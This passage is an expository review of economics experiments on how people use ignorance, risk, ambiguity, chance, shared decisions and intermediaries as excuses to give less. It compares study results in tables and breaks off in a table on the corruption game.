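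Exley and Kessler attribute avoidance to image concerns only to the extent that it increases when people's own money is at stake. In their first study, 67% avoided the information in the usual game and 54% did so when choosing between strangers. The difference is 13 percentage points, or 19% of the avoidance in the usual game. They repeated the comparison in five more studies.

| Study | Participants, largest payoff | Avoided information, own money at stake | Avoided information, two strangers | Share attributed to image concerns |
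|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online, $0.60 | 67% | 54% | 19% |
| 2 | Online, $0.60 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 | Online, $0.60 | 65% | 51% | 22% |
| 4 | Students, $6 | 62% | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | Online, $0.60 | 65% | 56% | 14% |
| 6 | Online, $6 | 73% | 52% | 29% |

The 2021 version of *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* covered only the first four studies, with 4,626 participants, and estimated the share at 19% to 34% at most. Adding the last two studies brings the total to 6,421 participants and widens the range to 14% to 34%. Exley and Kessler warn against relying on the exact percentages, but the share was well below half in every study.

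Other researchers had often compared the ignorance rate with the rate of selfishness in the plain game. In the first study, that comparison would have attributed 51% of avoidance to image concerns, because 67% avoided the information and only 33% were selfish when they knew the consequences. The comparison can overestimate image concerns because it counts generous people who miss the button or don't bother to click it as excuse-seekers. It can also underestimate them, because some selfish people who would take the money anyway may still avoid the information to feel better about it.

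Exley and Kessler also tested whether people pay less attention when none of the money is theirs. If they do, more people would overlook the information in the version with two strangers, and the subtraction would understate image concerns. In another version in the fifth study, the participant received both payoffs. She could earn $1.05 on average by looking, compared with 90 cents if she took A without looking. Yet 55% did not look, almost the same as the 56% who did not look when choosing between strangers. These people were giving up their own money, so they can hardly have wanted an excuse to be selfish.

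Many participants in the usual game also seem not to have thought about the information. In the first three studies, 65% to 72% avoided it, but only 53% to 59% of all participants in the conflict state chose A. Since nobody knew the state before looking, at least one in six of those who avoided the information must have chosen B, giving up ten cents for an option that was no better for the recipient on average.

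Even the 14% to 34% may be too high, because people who intend to take the money have no use for the information in the usual game. They may well look when choosing between two strangers, since helping then costs them nothing. Across the six studies, about 52% avoided the information when choosing between strangers and 48% looked. About a third of participants were selfish when they knew the consequences. If a third of the 48% did not look in the usual game because they would take A anyway, avoidance would rise by 16 points to 68%, almost exactly the average that Exley and Kessler observed. Selfishness would then explain the whole difference, without any image concerns. That goes too far, because some selfish people look out of curiosity, but simple selfishness could account for much of the difference.

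On the other hand, the subtraction counts only people who would have looked if their own money had not been at stake. People who would have overlooked the information anyway may also have been glad of an excuse. The reduction is larger as a share of the people who looked when choosing between strangers, ranging from 20% in the fifth study to 44% in the sixth.

Vu and Molho reply that inattention cannot be the only cause, because people who ask for the information are more generous than people who receive it automatically. Exley and Kessler would agree, since they found some additional avoidance in every study. But as the previous section explained, the difference in generosity does not show how much of the ignorance is strategic.

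Grossman and Hua have a better argument, which is that people readily overcome a default of ignorance when it no longer helps them excuse a selfish choice, as in the Santa Barbara experiment. But changing the default can also reduce inattention. Exley and Kessler tested this with payoffs that never required anyone to give up money for someone else. When participants had to choose explicitly whether to look, avoidance fell from 47% to 25% if their own money was involved, and from 45% to 20% if they were choosing between strangers. None of these people needed an excuse, so a large effect of the default doesn't by itself show that people were using ignorance as an excuse.

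People can be inattentive because it benefits them. In separate work on "motivated errors", Exley and Kessler found that people make mistakes that help them justify selfish choices. If people overlook the button more often when overlooking it benefits them, the subtraction already counts those cases as image concerns. Someone who missed the button by accident can still enjoy not knowing whom her choice hurts. In four of the five studies that measured selfish choices in the conflict state, these choices rose by 20 to 28 points when people could avoid the information. Recipients lost the same amount whether the decision-maker had been careless or looking for an excuse.

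## Risk and ambiguity as reasons not to give

Experiments with hidden payoffs cannot easily distinguish people who want an excuse from people who overlook the button that reveals the payoffs. Experiments with risk have less of this problem because they show every donor the chance of failure. Exley's 2016 experiment tested whether people treat that chance differently when it gives them a reason to keep their money.

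### Comparing a person's own money with a charity's

One hundred Stanford undergraduates took part, and the charity was the American Red Cross. Most people value a dollar for themselves more than a dollar for the Red Cross, so Exley first measured how much more. Each participant made 16 choices between $10 for themselves and a sum for the Red Cross, which rose from $0 to $30 in steps of $2. If a participant kept the $10 when the Red Cross would get $14 but gave it up at $16, $16 for the charity was worth about as much to them as $10 for themselves. This amount, X, was $16 for the median participant in the main analysis.

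The $10 and the X then became the prizes in two kinds of lottery. An own lottery paid the participant $10 with a known probability, and otherwise nothing. A charity lottery paid the Red Cross X with the same probability. Each of 28 later lists compared one lottery with a certain sum that rose from row to row, and the row where the participant switched to the certain sum showed what the lottery was worth to her. The certain sum could also go to either party, which gave four comparisons:

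- her own lottery or certain money for herself
- the charity's lottery or certain money for the charity
- her own lottery or certain money for the charity
- the charity's lottery or certain money for herself

As in the earlier example, an excuse is useful only when the lottery and the certain sum go to different parties. Someone looking for an excuse should then value the charity's lottery less, to justify taking the certain sum for herself. She should also value her own lottery more, to justify keeping it rather than giving the charity the certain sum.

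The table gives each lottery's average value as a percentage of its full prize, calculated from Exley's regression results for the 57 participants in the main analysis.

| Chance of payment | Own lottery, valued in own money | Own lottery, valued in charity money | Charity lottery, valued in charity money | Charity lottery, valued in own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 89% | 92% | 68% |
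| 75% | 71% | 75% | 74% | 57% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| 25% | 32% | 42% | 30% | 27% |
| 5% | 14% | 19% | 11% | 15% |

Suppose a participant values $16 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for herself, and is offered a 95% chance that the Red Cross gets $16. If she responds like the average participant and the alternative is certain money for the Red Cross, she values the lottery at 92% of $16, or about $14.70, which is equivalent to $9.20 for herself. But when the alternative is money for herself, she gives up the lottery for $6.80. The 5% chance of failure now lowers the value of the donation by 32%, four times the 8% reduction when she had nothing to gain.

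By contrast, she mostly values her own lotteries more when the alternative is money for the Red Cross. A coin flip for $10 is worth as much to her as $5.10 for herself, or about $8.20 for the Red Cross. Yet she gives up the coin flip only when the Red Cross would get $9.60.

Across all seven of Exley's probabilities, participants valued charity lotteries 9.8 percentage points less, and lotteries for themselves 5.3 points more, when they had to trade off money for themselves against money for the charity. About two thirds of participants leaned in the selfish direction on average. But when the charity had only a 5% chance of getting the money, participants valued its lottery slightly more if the alternative was money for themselves than if it was money for the charity.

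*A Model of Justification* (2020) points out that no stable preference can produce such choices. The average participant valued the charity's 95% lottery slightly above her own in charity money (92% versus 89%), but far below her own in her own money (68% versus 91%). Her preference between the two lotteries therefore depended on which kind of money she valued them in. According to Exley, 42% of participants valued the charity's lottery at least as highly as their own lottery in charity money, but below it in their own money.

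In the model, people choose what they want as long as some respectable set of values would justify it. Every respectable set gives a dollar for charity at least as much weight as a dollar for oneself, but the sets differ in how risk-averse they are. A person can therefore cite caution when she turns down a risky donation and a willingness to take risks when she keeps a risky payoff of her own.

### Explanations that do not need excuses

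Participants may have discounted the charity's lotteries because they did not trust the experimenter to pay the Red Cross, or the Red Cross to spend the money well. Exley argues that this distrust would not explain why they valued their own lotteries more highly. When she replaced the charity with another participant in a version with 44 students, the effects were at least as large.

Noisy answers are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Someone who finds a comparison difficult may switch near the middle of the list, which makes likely prizes look less valuable and unlikely prizes more valuable. Oprea (2024) found that some well-known anomalies in how people value lotteries also appear when nothing depends on chance. In the riskless version, participants valued a set of boxes knowing that they would receive the average of the contents, as Oprea explains in a reply to a critique by Banki and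 colleagues. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) estimates that ignoring inattentive mistakes on one common type of task biases measured risk aversion by 50% for the median person.

Comparing one's own money with a charity's is probably harder than comparing two sums for the same party, and the table shows signs of a pull toward the middle. With the tradeoff, the average value of the two 95% lotteries fell from 91% to 79%, while that of the two 5% lotteries rose from 12% to 17%. If noise affected the participant's and the charity's lotteries equally, it would account for about half of the drop in the value of the charity's 95% lottery. This may overstate the noise, since own lotteries at 91% had little room to rise. But a pull toward the middle cannot explain why the value of the participant's own coin flip rose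 while the charity's fell, since both started at about 50%.

The exchange rate is another possible source of error. Of the 100 participants, 42 refused to give up $10 even when the Red Cross would get $30, so the first list could not measure their X. Suppose one of them would give up $10 only for a $60 donation, but the experimenter sets his X at $30 because the list ends there. A coin flip for a $30 donation is worth $2.50 to him, or 25% of $10. His own coin flip is worth $5, so he will keep it unless the charity gets the full $30, or 100% of the supposed X. He seems to avoid risk when the charity bears it and seek risk when he does, although he values both coin flips consistently and is not making excuses.

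Exley therefore left these participants out of the main analysis. Including them, with X set at $30, made the effects much larger, as one would expect from this error. Leaving them out makes the estimates more reliable, but the results apply mainly to people with some interest in giving to the Red Cross.

A milder version of the same error could affect the other 57. Suppose a dollar of their own was worth a fifth more to them, relative to the charity's money, than the first list suggested. This might be because they cared more about their first few dollars than about later ones, or because they answered the first list more generously than they felt. Suppose also that noise moved their answers a fifth of the way toward the middle whenever there was a tradeoff. With the lists' maximum value of 100%, these two assumptions reproduce all the averages in the table to within about four points, without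 any excuses.

This rough calculation does not show that either assumption is true. Exley also rounded each X up, which should make participants look less selfish in the later lists. Some participants were fair when they knew the consequences but stayed ignorant in a hidden-information game. They discounted charity lotteries by about 15 points, compared with about 6 for those who were fair and chose to know. We would expect this difference if participants were seeking excuses, but not if their choices were simply noisy.

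### A smaller effect in the replication

A graduate class in Pittsburgh repeated the experiment in 2018 and 2019. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, replaced the Red Cross with a local children's hospital and read an appeal for it aloud. They also cut the number of lists from 30 to 17 and asked participants to mark a single switching point on each, which reduced the number of decisions from 600 to 17.

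The tradeoff again made participants value charity lotteries less, but by 4.7 points instead of 9.8 (p = 0.031). It raised the value of own lotteries by 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 in the original, and this increase could easily be chance (p = 0.44). However, the p-value implies a plausible range of about −3 to 8 points, which also includes the original estimate. The replication had 56 usable participants, enough to detect effects as large as the original ones but not effects half that size. It therefore supports the finding about charity risk but leaves the finding about own risk uncertain. This matters because the own-risk result was Exley's main answer to the suspicion that participants distrusted the charity.

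The smaller effect may be closer to the truth, since first estimates are often too large. But participants may also have wanted an excuse less when the money went to a children's hospital, and making fewer decisions may have reduced the noise in their choices. The same class also repeated the hidden-information game with more than 200 people. Selfish choices rose from 17% to 55% when participants could avoid learning the facts, about the same increase as in 2007.

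Ahumada and colleagues also checked whether the same people used both excuses, and found that those who avoided information were not especially likely to discount risky donations. The original data also showed no link when they classified people in their simpler way. They suggest that measurement error may hide a real connection, or that people who have just used one excuse make up for it by behaving better in the next task. These results give little reason to believe that some people habitually make excuses.

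### When nobody knows the odds

Real donors rarely know the probability that a gift will fail, for example because a charity's staff embezzle or mismanage the money. The cost of giving can be ambiguous too. A person who donates a kidney may lose wages and pay for travel and medicine, and cannot predict the total. Most people dislike ambiguity when their own money is at stake. If drawing a red ball wins a prize, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix.

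Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, found that people can take a more favorable view of ambiguity when it helps them justify being unfair. Their dictators chose between a fairly equal division and an unfair one that gave the dictator more and the recipient less. In the unfair division, the recipient's payment depended on a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. More dictators chose the unfair division when the lottery was ambiguous than when they knew the odds.

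According to *A Model of Justification*, participants preferred the risky lottery when they chose directly between it and the ambiguous one, so they did not simply enjoy ambiguity. The working-paper version of the study, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, proposes that dictators reconciled self-interest with fairness by judging the ambiguous lottery too favorably, citing their higher estimates as evidence. Because the mix of balls was unknown, a dictator could imagine that most of them were red.

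The participants in Exley's experiment seemed too pessimistic about the lottery that a generous choice gave the charity, whereas these dictators seemed too optimistic about the lottery that an unfair choice gave the recipient. Both errors make the selfish option look better.

Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, object that the dictators gave their estimates after their decisions, so the estimates may reflect a self-serving memory of what they had done. They therefore applied the four-comparison method to ambiguity, using choices alone. Their 200 participants in France picked one of three well-known charities and then valued lotteries whose chance of paying was 50%, somewhere between 25% and 75%, or completely unknown. A circle on the screen showed the two outcomes as portions, and under ambiguity the portions kept changing size.

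Participants valued every kind of lottery less when it was ambiguous. When there was no tradeoff between themselves and the charity, ambiguity lowered the average value of their own lotteries from 47% to 43% and of the charity's lotteries from 45% to 40%. This is ordinary dislike of ambiguity, and it was about as strong for the charity's lotteries as for their own. Researchers who only counted donations might have mistaken it for an excuse not to give.

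The tradeoff had about the same effect under ambiguity as under risk. It raised the value of own lotteries by 28.3 points under risk and 29.8 under ambiguity, and the plausible range for the difference is roughly −3 to 6 points. It lowered the value of charity lotteries by 9.2 points under risk and 6.9 under ambiguity. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of uncertainty as excuses not to give, and that it matters little which kind they face.

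Those figures include 71 people who would not give up €10 even for a €30 donation, so they may overstate the use of excuses, as described above. The next table excludes such participants and compares how much the tradeoff changed the value of each kind of lottery, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Participants | Own lottery | Other party's lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exley, charity | 57 | +5.3 | −9.8 |
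| Exley, another student | 29 | +10.2 | −12.4 |
| Ahumada and colleagues, charity | 56 | +2.1 (not significant) | −4.7 |
| Garcia and colleagues, charity, risk | 107 | +17.2 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Garcia and colleagues, charity, ambiguity | 107 | +20.7 | −1.2 (not significant) |

Every change is in the selfish direction, which would be unlikely if none of the effects were real. But the effect appears in different places across the experiments. The Pittsburgh students discounted the charity's risk and hardly changed their view of their own risk, while the French participants did the reverse. Different probabilities may explain some of this. The largest drop for charity lotteries at Stanford came with very likely prizes, which the French experiment never used. Garcia and colleagues also suggest that their participants, who made fewer decisions, may have remembered their earlier answers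 and stuck to them.

They acknowledge that uncertainty could also reduce giving if some people judge fairness by each party's chances and others by the final result. Donors would then be sincerely applying a rule of fairness that happens to cost them less when outcomes are uncertain.

The French results also do not directly contradict Haisley and Weber. In the French experiment, a selfish choice left the charity with nothing and gave the participant either certain money or her own lottery, so there was no uncertain harm to be optimistic about. Cettolin, Riedl and Tran did make recipients' payoffs uncertain in a 2017 study, and Garcia and colleagues report that dictators behaved much the same under risk and ambiguity. The 2010 finding that ambiguity provides an extra excuse is therefore less secure than the more general finding that people use uncertainty to justify keeping money.

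### When uncertainty does not reduce generosity

*Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* (Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, 2022) tested whether people who dislike uncertainty more are less likely to support uncertain causes, as they should be if that dislike is the main reason people refuse. The study used real charities and 1,245 participants in the United Kingdom. Some charities did work with predictable results, such as running a soup kitchen, while others had a small and hard-to-measure chance of preventing something rare, such as a nuclear war. Participants' attitudes to risk and ambiguity did not predict which kind they supported, and further tests suggested that any effect was negligible. This fits the idea that "it might not work" is often not a donor's real reason, but it doesn't show that the real reason is selfish, since a donor may care more about hunger than about nuclear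 war.

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes also cite experiments in which uncertainty made people more generous. (Their summary should be read with some care, because it reverses Haisley and Weber's result.) Chen and Zhong found that uncertainty increased sharing in dictator games and reduced lying in dice games. Mesa-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano found that dictators were more generous when their choice might not take effect.

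For example, a $5 gift that takes effect only half the time costs the dictator $2.50 on average and does half as much good. Someone who cares only about average payoffs has no reason to change her decision. But if she also wants to think of herself as a person who would give $5, she can now keep that self-image at half the price. This explanation is uncertain, however, because Grossman's 2015 experiment also varied how likely a choice was to take effect and found no sign of self-image concern.

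In *If the Worst Comes to the Worst* (Engel and Goerg, 2018), chance determined how much money the recipient already had. This uncertainty about need did not reduce generosity. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes report that when Engel and Goerg left out selfish dictators, donations were higher under uncertainty than under certainty. This increase is weaker evidence than the absence of a fall, because if uncertainty led some people who would have given a little to give nothing, leaving them out would raise the average.

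These cases seem to differ in what is uncertain. If a gift may fail, people have a reason to keep their money, because the donation could be wasted. The chance that a recipient has nothing is a reason to give, because otherwise a person in need could go without help. When the whole choice may not take effect, the uncertainty reduces the cost of giving as much as the benefit, so keeping the money is no easier to defend.

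But a dictator who did not know how much the recipient had could also have told herself that the recipient was probably well off. The dictators in the 2010 experiment seem to have been equally optimistic about an ambiguous lottery. People may find it harder to be this optimistic when they know the odds, or they may be less willing to gamble when someone could end up with nothing. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which explanation is right.

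## Chance, shared decisions and intermediaries as cover

A donor who turns down a risky charity can say that the gift might have failed. Other excuses shift responsibility for the outcome to a computer, bad luck or someone else who took part in the decision. Dana and colleagues' 2007 study of hidden payoffs also tested two excuses of this kind. In both tests, dictators could again aim for $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, or for $5 each.

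### A timer that may choose first

In the first test, a computer could cut the dictator off before she chose and pick one of the two options at random. The recipient never learned whether this had happened, so a recipient who got $1 could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had made the choice.

*Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that the timer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators before they chose. Of the 22 who did choose, 12 (55%) took the $6, compared with 26% in the plain game.

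Some of the seven may have waited on purpose. A dictator who lets the computer decide has an even chance of getting the extra dollar, and she can tell herself that she never chose to take it. But others may just have been slow, and the results don't show who waited on purpose.

The result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. If the plain-game group had only 19 members, a two-sided test comparing its 5 selfish dictators with the 12 of 22 under the timer gives a p-value of about 0.11. The seven who ran out of time may also have differed from the rest. If all of them would have chosen the fair split, the selfish share would have been 12 of 29, or 41%. Van der Weele and colleagues also report that 59% of all outcomes under the timer, or 17 of 29, were unfair, but this figure is partly due to chance, because the computer must have picked the unfair split in five of the seven games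 it decided.

### Two people who must both be selfish

In the second test, two dictators chose at the same time. If both chose A, each of them got $6 and the recipient got $1. If either chose B, all three got $5, so each dictator could guarantee the fair outcome on her own. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that 65% chose A, compared with 26% of those who decided alone.

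If each dictator had been selfish 26% of the time, both would have chosen A in about 7% of pairs. At 65%, both choose A in about 42% of pairs. The second dictator could have protected the recipient, but adding one made the recipient more likely to end up with $1.

Dana and colleagues compare the situation to driving past a stranded motorist. The driver can tell herself that someone else will stop, even if that is unlikely. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) gives an example about ice cream. Bob and Alice each choose vanilla when deciding alone, because people consider chocolate sinful. If they get chocolate only when both ask for it, they may both choose it, because nobody can single either of them out.

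As the first section mentioned, though, a recipient who gets $1 can infer that both dictators chose A. A selfish choice stays hidden only if the other dictator chose B, and then it earns nothing extra. So the result may instead reflect diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for an outcome when others share in causing it. Even when both choices are known, each dictator may expect only part of the blame.

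Some dictators may also have switched without needing an excuse, because choosing B in the two-dictator game can cost the other dictator a dollar as well. In the earlier benchmark, a person values each dollar that others get as much as θ dollars of her own. Alone, she prefers the fair outcome if θ is above 1/4. With a second dictator, the selfish outcome is worth 6 + 7θ to her and the fair one 5 + 10θ, so she prefers the fair outcome only if θ is above 1/3. Anyone with θ between 1/4 and 1/3 would therefore switch to A while caring about others' payoffs as much as before. But a great many people would have to fall in that narrow range to explain a rise from 26% to 65%.

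Other experiments also find less generosity when people decide together, but the reasons may differ. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite a study by Luhan and colleagues in which dictators sent 23.4% of their money when deciding alone and 10.8% when deciding in teams of three. In another study they cite, by Panchanathan and colleagues, a lone dictator gave 27.8%, each of two dictators gave 11.6%, and each of three gave 8.8%. If these dictators all started with the same sum and their gifts went to one recipient, he got about 23% of that sum from two dictators and 26% from three, nearly as much as from one. Most of the fall in individual giving could therefore come from people splitting the cost of helping, which is reasonable and needs no excuse. Nobody could split the cost in the two-dictator game of 2007, because one dictator choosing B was enough and a second B added nothing.

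Direct measures of responsibility also have problems. In a study by Forsyth and colleagues, group members divided 100 responsibility points among themselves after a shared task, and people in larger groups gave themselves fewer points. But an equal division gives each person 50 points in a pair and 12.5 in a group of eight, so the average has to fall even if nobody feels less responsible.

### Copying what chance might have done

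Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, designed a cleaner test of whether people use chance as cover for selfish choices. Dictators divided $20 between themselves and a recipient, but with a known probability, a fixed division replaced their choice. The recipient saw the final division but not whether the dictator had chosen it.

In one version, when chance determined the outcome, the recipient received either $1 or $19 with equal probability. The researchers included the $19 because dictators in a pilot had tried to compensate recipients for a lottery biased against them. Each dictator chose how to divide the money at each of four probabilities that chance would intervene: 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. The table shows how the 29 dictators in this version divided the money when the decision was theirs.

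| Probability that chance intervenes | Gave $0 | Gave $1 | Gave $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 3% | 69% |
| 75% | 10% | 48% | 34% |

The number who gave exactly $1 rose from one dictator to 14. In another version, with 30 dictators, chance could give the recipient nothing instead of $1. Gifts of nothing became more common as the probability rose, and no dictator gave $1. So dictators were copying what chance might have given, rather than showing a general liking for small gifts. Across both versions, copying increased significantly as the probability rose from 0% to 25% and from 25% to 50%, but not from 50% to 75%.

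A higher probability gives better cover because a smaller share of the $1 outcomes are the dictator's choice. Suppose there are 100 pairs. At 75%, chance imposes $1 on 37 or 38 recipients. Another 25 dictators get to choose, and 12 of them give $1, so only about a quarter of the recipients who get $1 got it from a dictator who chose it. If the same share of dictators gave $1 when the probability was 25%, that figure would be about three quarters.

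Andreoni and Bernheim explain the results with a model in which a dictator's utility is

F(1 − x, m) + tG(x − ½)

Here x is the share she gives away, so she keeps 1 − x, and m is how fair other people think she is. G is highest when she gives half, and t is how much she cares about fairness. Other people can't observe t, so they infer it from the outcome.

A dictator can show that she cares more about fairness by giving more, but only up to half, because a gift above half is unequal too. The fairest people therefore all give half. Giving slightly less would save a dictator very little money and show that she is not among the fairest. When chance can also impose a small gift, the least fair people choose that same amount. As chance intervenes more often, a small gift becomes weaker evidence of unfairness, so somewhat fairer people give it too.

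This is strong evidence of concern for social image. The dictators chose only after learning that chance had not intervened, so they knew that they were responsible for the result, though the audience could not be sure. Their options also paid the same whatever the probability of intervention had been. A selfish dictator who did not care about the audience would have kept all $20, while those who gave $1 sacrificed it to make the result look like chance.

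But the experiment was designed to make people care about their image. At the end, everyone in the room saw who the dictators and recipients were and what each pair had received. The effect may be much smaller when people are anonymous. Andreoni and Bernheim cite work by Koch and Normann in which the recipient's opinion had little influence on dictators who were sufficiently removed from the recipient. Giving $1 may also have seemed more acceptable the more likely it was that $1 would be imposed. Dictators would then have been following a changed norm rather than trying to hide their choice, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

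### Flipping a coin in private

Chance can also help people deceive themselves. In 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked participants to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered no reward. The stranger would think the assignment was random. Participants had a coin they could flip in private.

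About half of the participants, ten people, flipped the coin. Nine of them gave themselves the better task, about the same share as among those who did not flip. With a fair coin, at least nine out of ten people would win the better task only about 1% of the time. Yet the people who flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral than did those who took the better task without flipping.

Someone who flips a coin without first deciding what heads means can easily choose its meaning afterwards. In a 1999 follow-up, Batson and colleagues therefore labeled the two sides, but people who flipped the coin still gave themselves the better task far more than half the time. This bias disappeared when participants sat facing a mirror, which was meant to make them think about their own standards.

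The stranger would have thought the assignment was random in any case, so participants didn't need to flip the coin to impress him, and the mirror didn't add an observer. This suggests that they used the coin to protect their self-image, whereas the copied $1 gifts protected social image. But the groups were small, and some participants may have wanted to be able to tell the experimenter that they had used the coin.

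People may also choose chance openly because it sounds fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to split $10 and the other could reject the proposal. The proposer could offer $5 each, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin flip decide between the two. On average, the coin flip would give the proposer $6.50 and the other player $3.50. Among proposers, 81% considered the coin flip fair, compared with 51% of the other players. Proposers guessed that 76% of the other players would consider it fair. A coin flip treats both players equally only if its possible outcomes are equally good for both, but here one outcome was an even split and the other favored the proposer.

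### Hiring someone else to decide

A landlord who feels uncomfortable raising a tenant's rent can hire a management company and never discuss the amount. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) tested whether people use agents this way. Some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others chose an agent to decide for them. Agents earned more when more people hired them.

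Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. The person who hired the agent could get a selfish split without choosing or asking for one, simply by leaving an agent who gave away more than she liked. The agent could tell himself that he was doing what his clients wanted.

Competition among agents is part of the explanation, since an agent who shared generously risked losing clients. But clients would leave him only if they preferred someone less generous. If they had wanted to share as much as people did when they decided for themselves, they should have chosen agents who shared that much.

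Delegation can also reduce blame from other people. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher had one player in a group of four choose between giving everyone 5 points and an unfair split that gave her and a second player 9 points each and the two recipients 1 point each. She could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the recipients could pay to punish the others.

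When the first player chose the unfair split herself, recipients punished her heavily. When she delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, recipients directed most of the punishment at him and punished her much less. This gave first players a good reason to delegate, and they did so far more often when recipients could punish them than when recipients could not.

The second player also earned 9 points from the unfair split, so the first player could easily guess what he might do. Recipients could guess this too, and they could see exactly who had done what, so delegation shifted blame without hiding anything. This makes the diffusion account of the two-dictator game more believable, because people whose actions are fully visible can still expect less blame if somebody else takes part.

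Machines may give people some of the same cover for being less generous (a later section covers delegation to machines). In *Intermediated Social Preferences*, Chen found that online workers split a bonus less generously when an algorithm might implement the split than when the experimenter averaged or randomly drew the decisions of human graders.

### When there is something to repay

In all these experiments, the recipient had done nothing to earn the money. Van der Weele and colleagues tested whether the timer also weakens reciprocity, which means returning a kindness or punishing a harm.

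The study used a trust game in which both players start with 20 points. The first player can send 0, 10 or 20 points to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. If she sends all 20, the second player has 80 points. He can return 40, which leaves them equal, or keep everything and leave her with nothing. At €0.15 a point, keeping everything earns him an extra €6.

Half of the 256 participants played with a timer like the one from 2007, and the first player never learned whether the second player or the computer had decided. The timer did not significantly change how often second players returned money, whether the first player had sent 10 points (p = 0.85) or 20 (p = 0.59). First players sent about as much with the timer as without it, so they apparently did not expect second players to exploit it.

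The same people also played a game in which the first player could take points from the second, who could then pay to punish her. A second player looking for an excuse could have avoided paying and let the first player believe that the computer had made the lenient decision. The timer again made no significant difference. Across both games, the computer made only 2 of the 256 decisions that second players faced under the timer.

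Each group had 64 people in the role of second player, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. But it would probably have detected a change like the original one, from 26% to 55%. It is therefore fairly good evidence that the timer does not have the same effect on reciprocity as it seemed to have on giving to a stranger.

Van der Weele and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is a more stable motive than generosity in the dictator game. But they did not run the plain dictator game with a timer in Frankfurt. The original effect came from a few dozen people in another laboratory, so the timer might have failed to make Frankfurt students more selfish in that game too. The second players also stated what they would do in each case before they knew whether anyone had trusted them. This may have encouraged them to follow a rule about what people owe each other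 instead of reacting to the temptation.

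## Convenient beliefs and convenient mistakes about recipients and charities

In the trust game, people who had something to repay seem to have ignored the excuse the timer gave them. But how much a person thinks she owes someone depends partly on her opinion of him, and she may be able to change that opinion. If she decides that a recipient is greedy or that a charity wastes its donations, she can keep her money and still see herself as generous to those who deserve it. In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011) quote a French proverb that whoever wants to kill his dog accuses it of rabies.

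### Telling a convenient belief from an honest one

People who take more from others often think worse of them, but they may have held that opinion before they took anything. *On self-serving strategic beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2020) studies a game in which two players start with 10 chips each. The first player takes as many of the second player's chips as she likes. The second player can then take chips from her, but he gives up half a chip for each one he takes, so he cannot take anything back if she leaves him with nothing.

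First players who took all 10 chips thought the second player would have taken 8.2 from them if they had taken none. Those who took fewer than 10 guessed 4.2. The first group may have talked themselves into a low opinion of the second player so that they could take his chips. Or they may have honestly expected him to take theirs, and protected themselves.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by randomly giving some people more to gain from thinking badly of a recipient or charity, while keeping the facts they are judging the same. Random assignment should make the groups equally trusting on average, so a difference in their beliefs must come from what they had to gain or from something else the experimenter changed along with it. Paying for accurate guesses gives people a reason to report what they really think.

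Ideally, the experimenter would also measure beliefs before and after the motive appears, to see who changed their mind. But people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. In the chip game and in Di Tella and Perez-Truglia's 2011 design, players stated their beliefs only after choosing. They may therefore have adopted those beliefs after the choice, like Haisley and Weber's dictators.

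### The corruption game

Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, randomly varied how much one player could take from another. In the version they preferred, which Ging-Jehli and colleagues describe in detail, an allocator and a seller had 10 tokens each. The allocator could move tokens between them, and at the same time the seller chose the price at which the experimenter would buy all 20. Each player earned 1.50 pesos per token at the high price and 0.50 at the low price, but the low price also gave the seller a side payment of 5 pesos. A seller who chose the low price was like an official who sells a public company too cheaply in return for a bribe.

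Some allocators could take at most two of the seller's tokens, and others could take up to eight. Sellers did not know which limit applied, so it could not affect what they did, and the allocators knew this. Allocators also earned 5 pesos for each correct guess about the sellers.

The 31 allocators with the lower limit took 1.35 tokens on average and guessed that 48% of sellers had accepted the side payment. The 34 with the higher limit took 6.59 tokens and guessed 64%. When asked about their own seller, 48% of the first group thought he had accepted the payment, compared with 85% of the second. Di Tella and colleagues concluded that people avoid altruism by distorting their beliefs about how altruistic others are.

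Ging-Jehli and colleagues mention a less interesting explanation, which is that people find it hard to ignore what they know when they guess what someone else will do. The side payment benefits a seller only if he ends up with fewer than five tokens. With two tokens, he earns 6 pesos by accepting and 3 by refusing. With eight, he earns 9 by accepting and 12 by refusing. An allocator who could take only two tokens knew that accepting would cost her seller money. If she forgot that he did not know this, she would sincerely have expected him to refuse.

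### Which group was biased

Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the corruption game in Zurich with 106 allocators. They also asked 55 people who had read the same instructions but had no stake in the game to guess, for a similar prize, what the sellers had done. The table compares the average guesses of the share of sellers who accepted the side payment with the actual share.

| Experiment | Allocators who could take 2 tokens | Allocators who could take 8 tokens | Neutral observers | Actual share |
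|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, first version | 49% | 69% | not measured | 75% |
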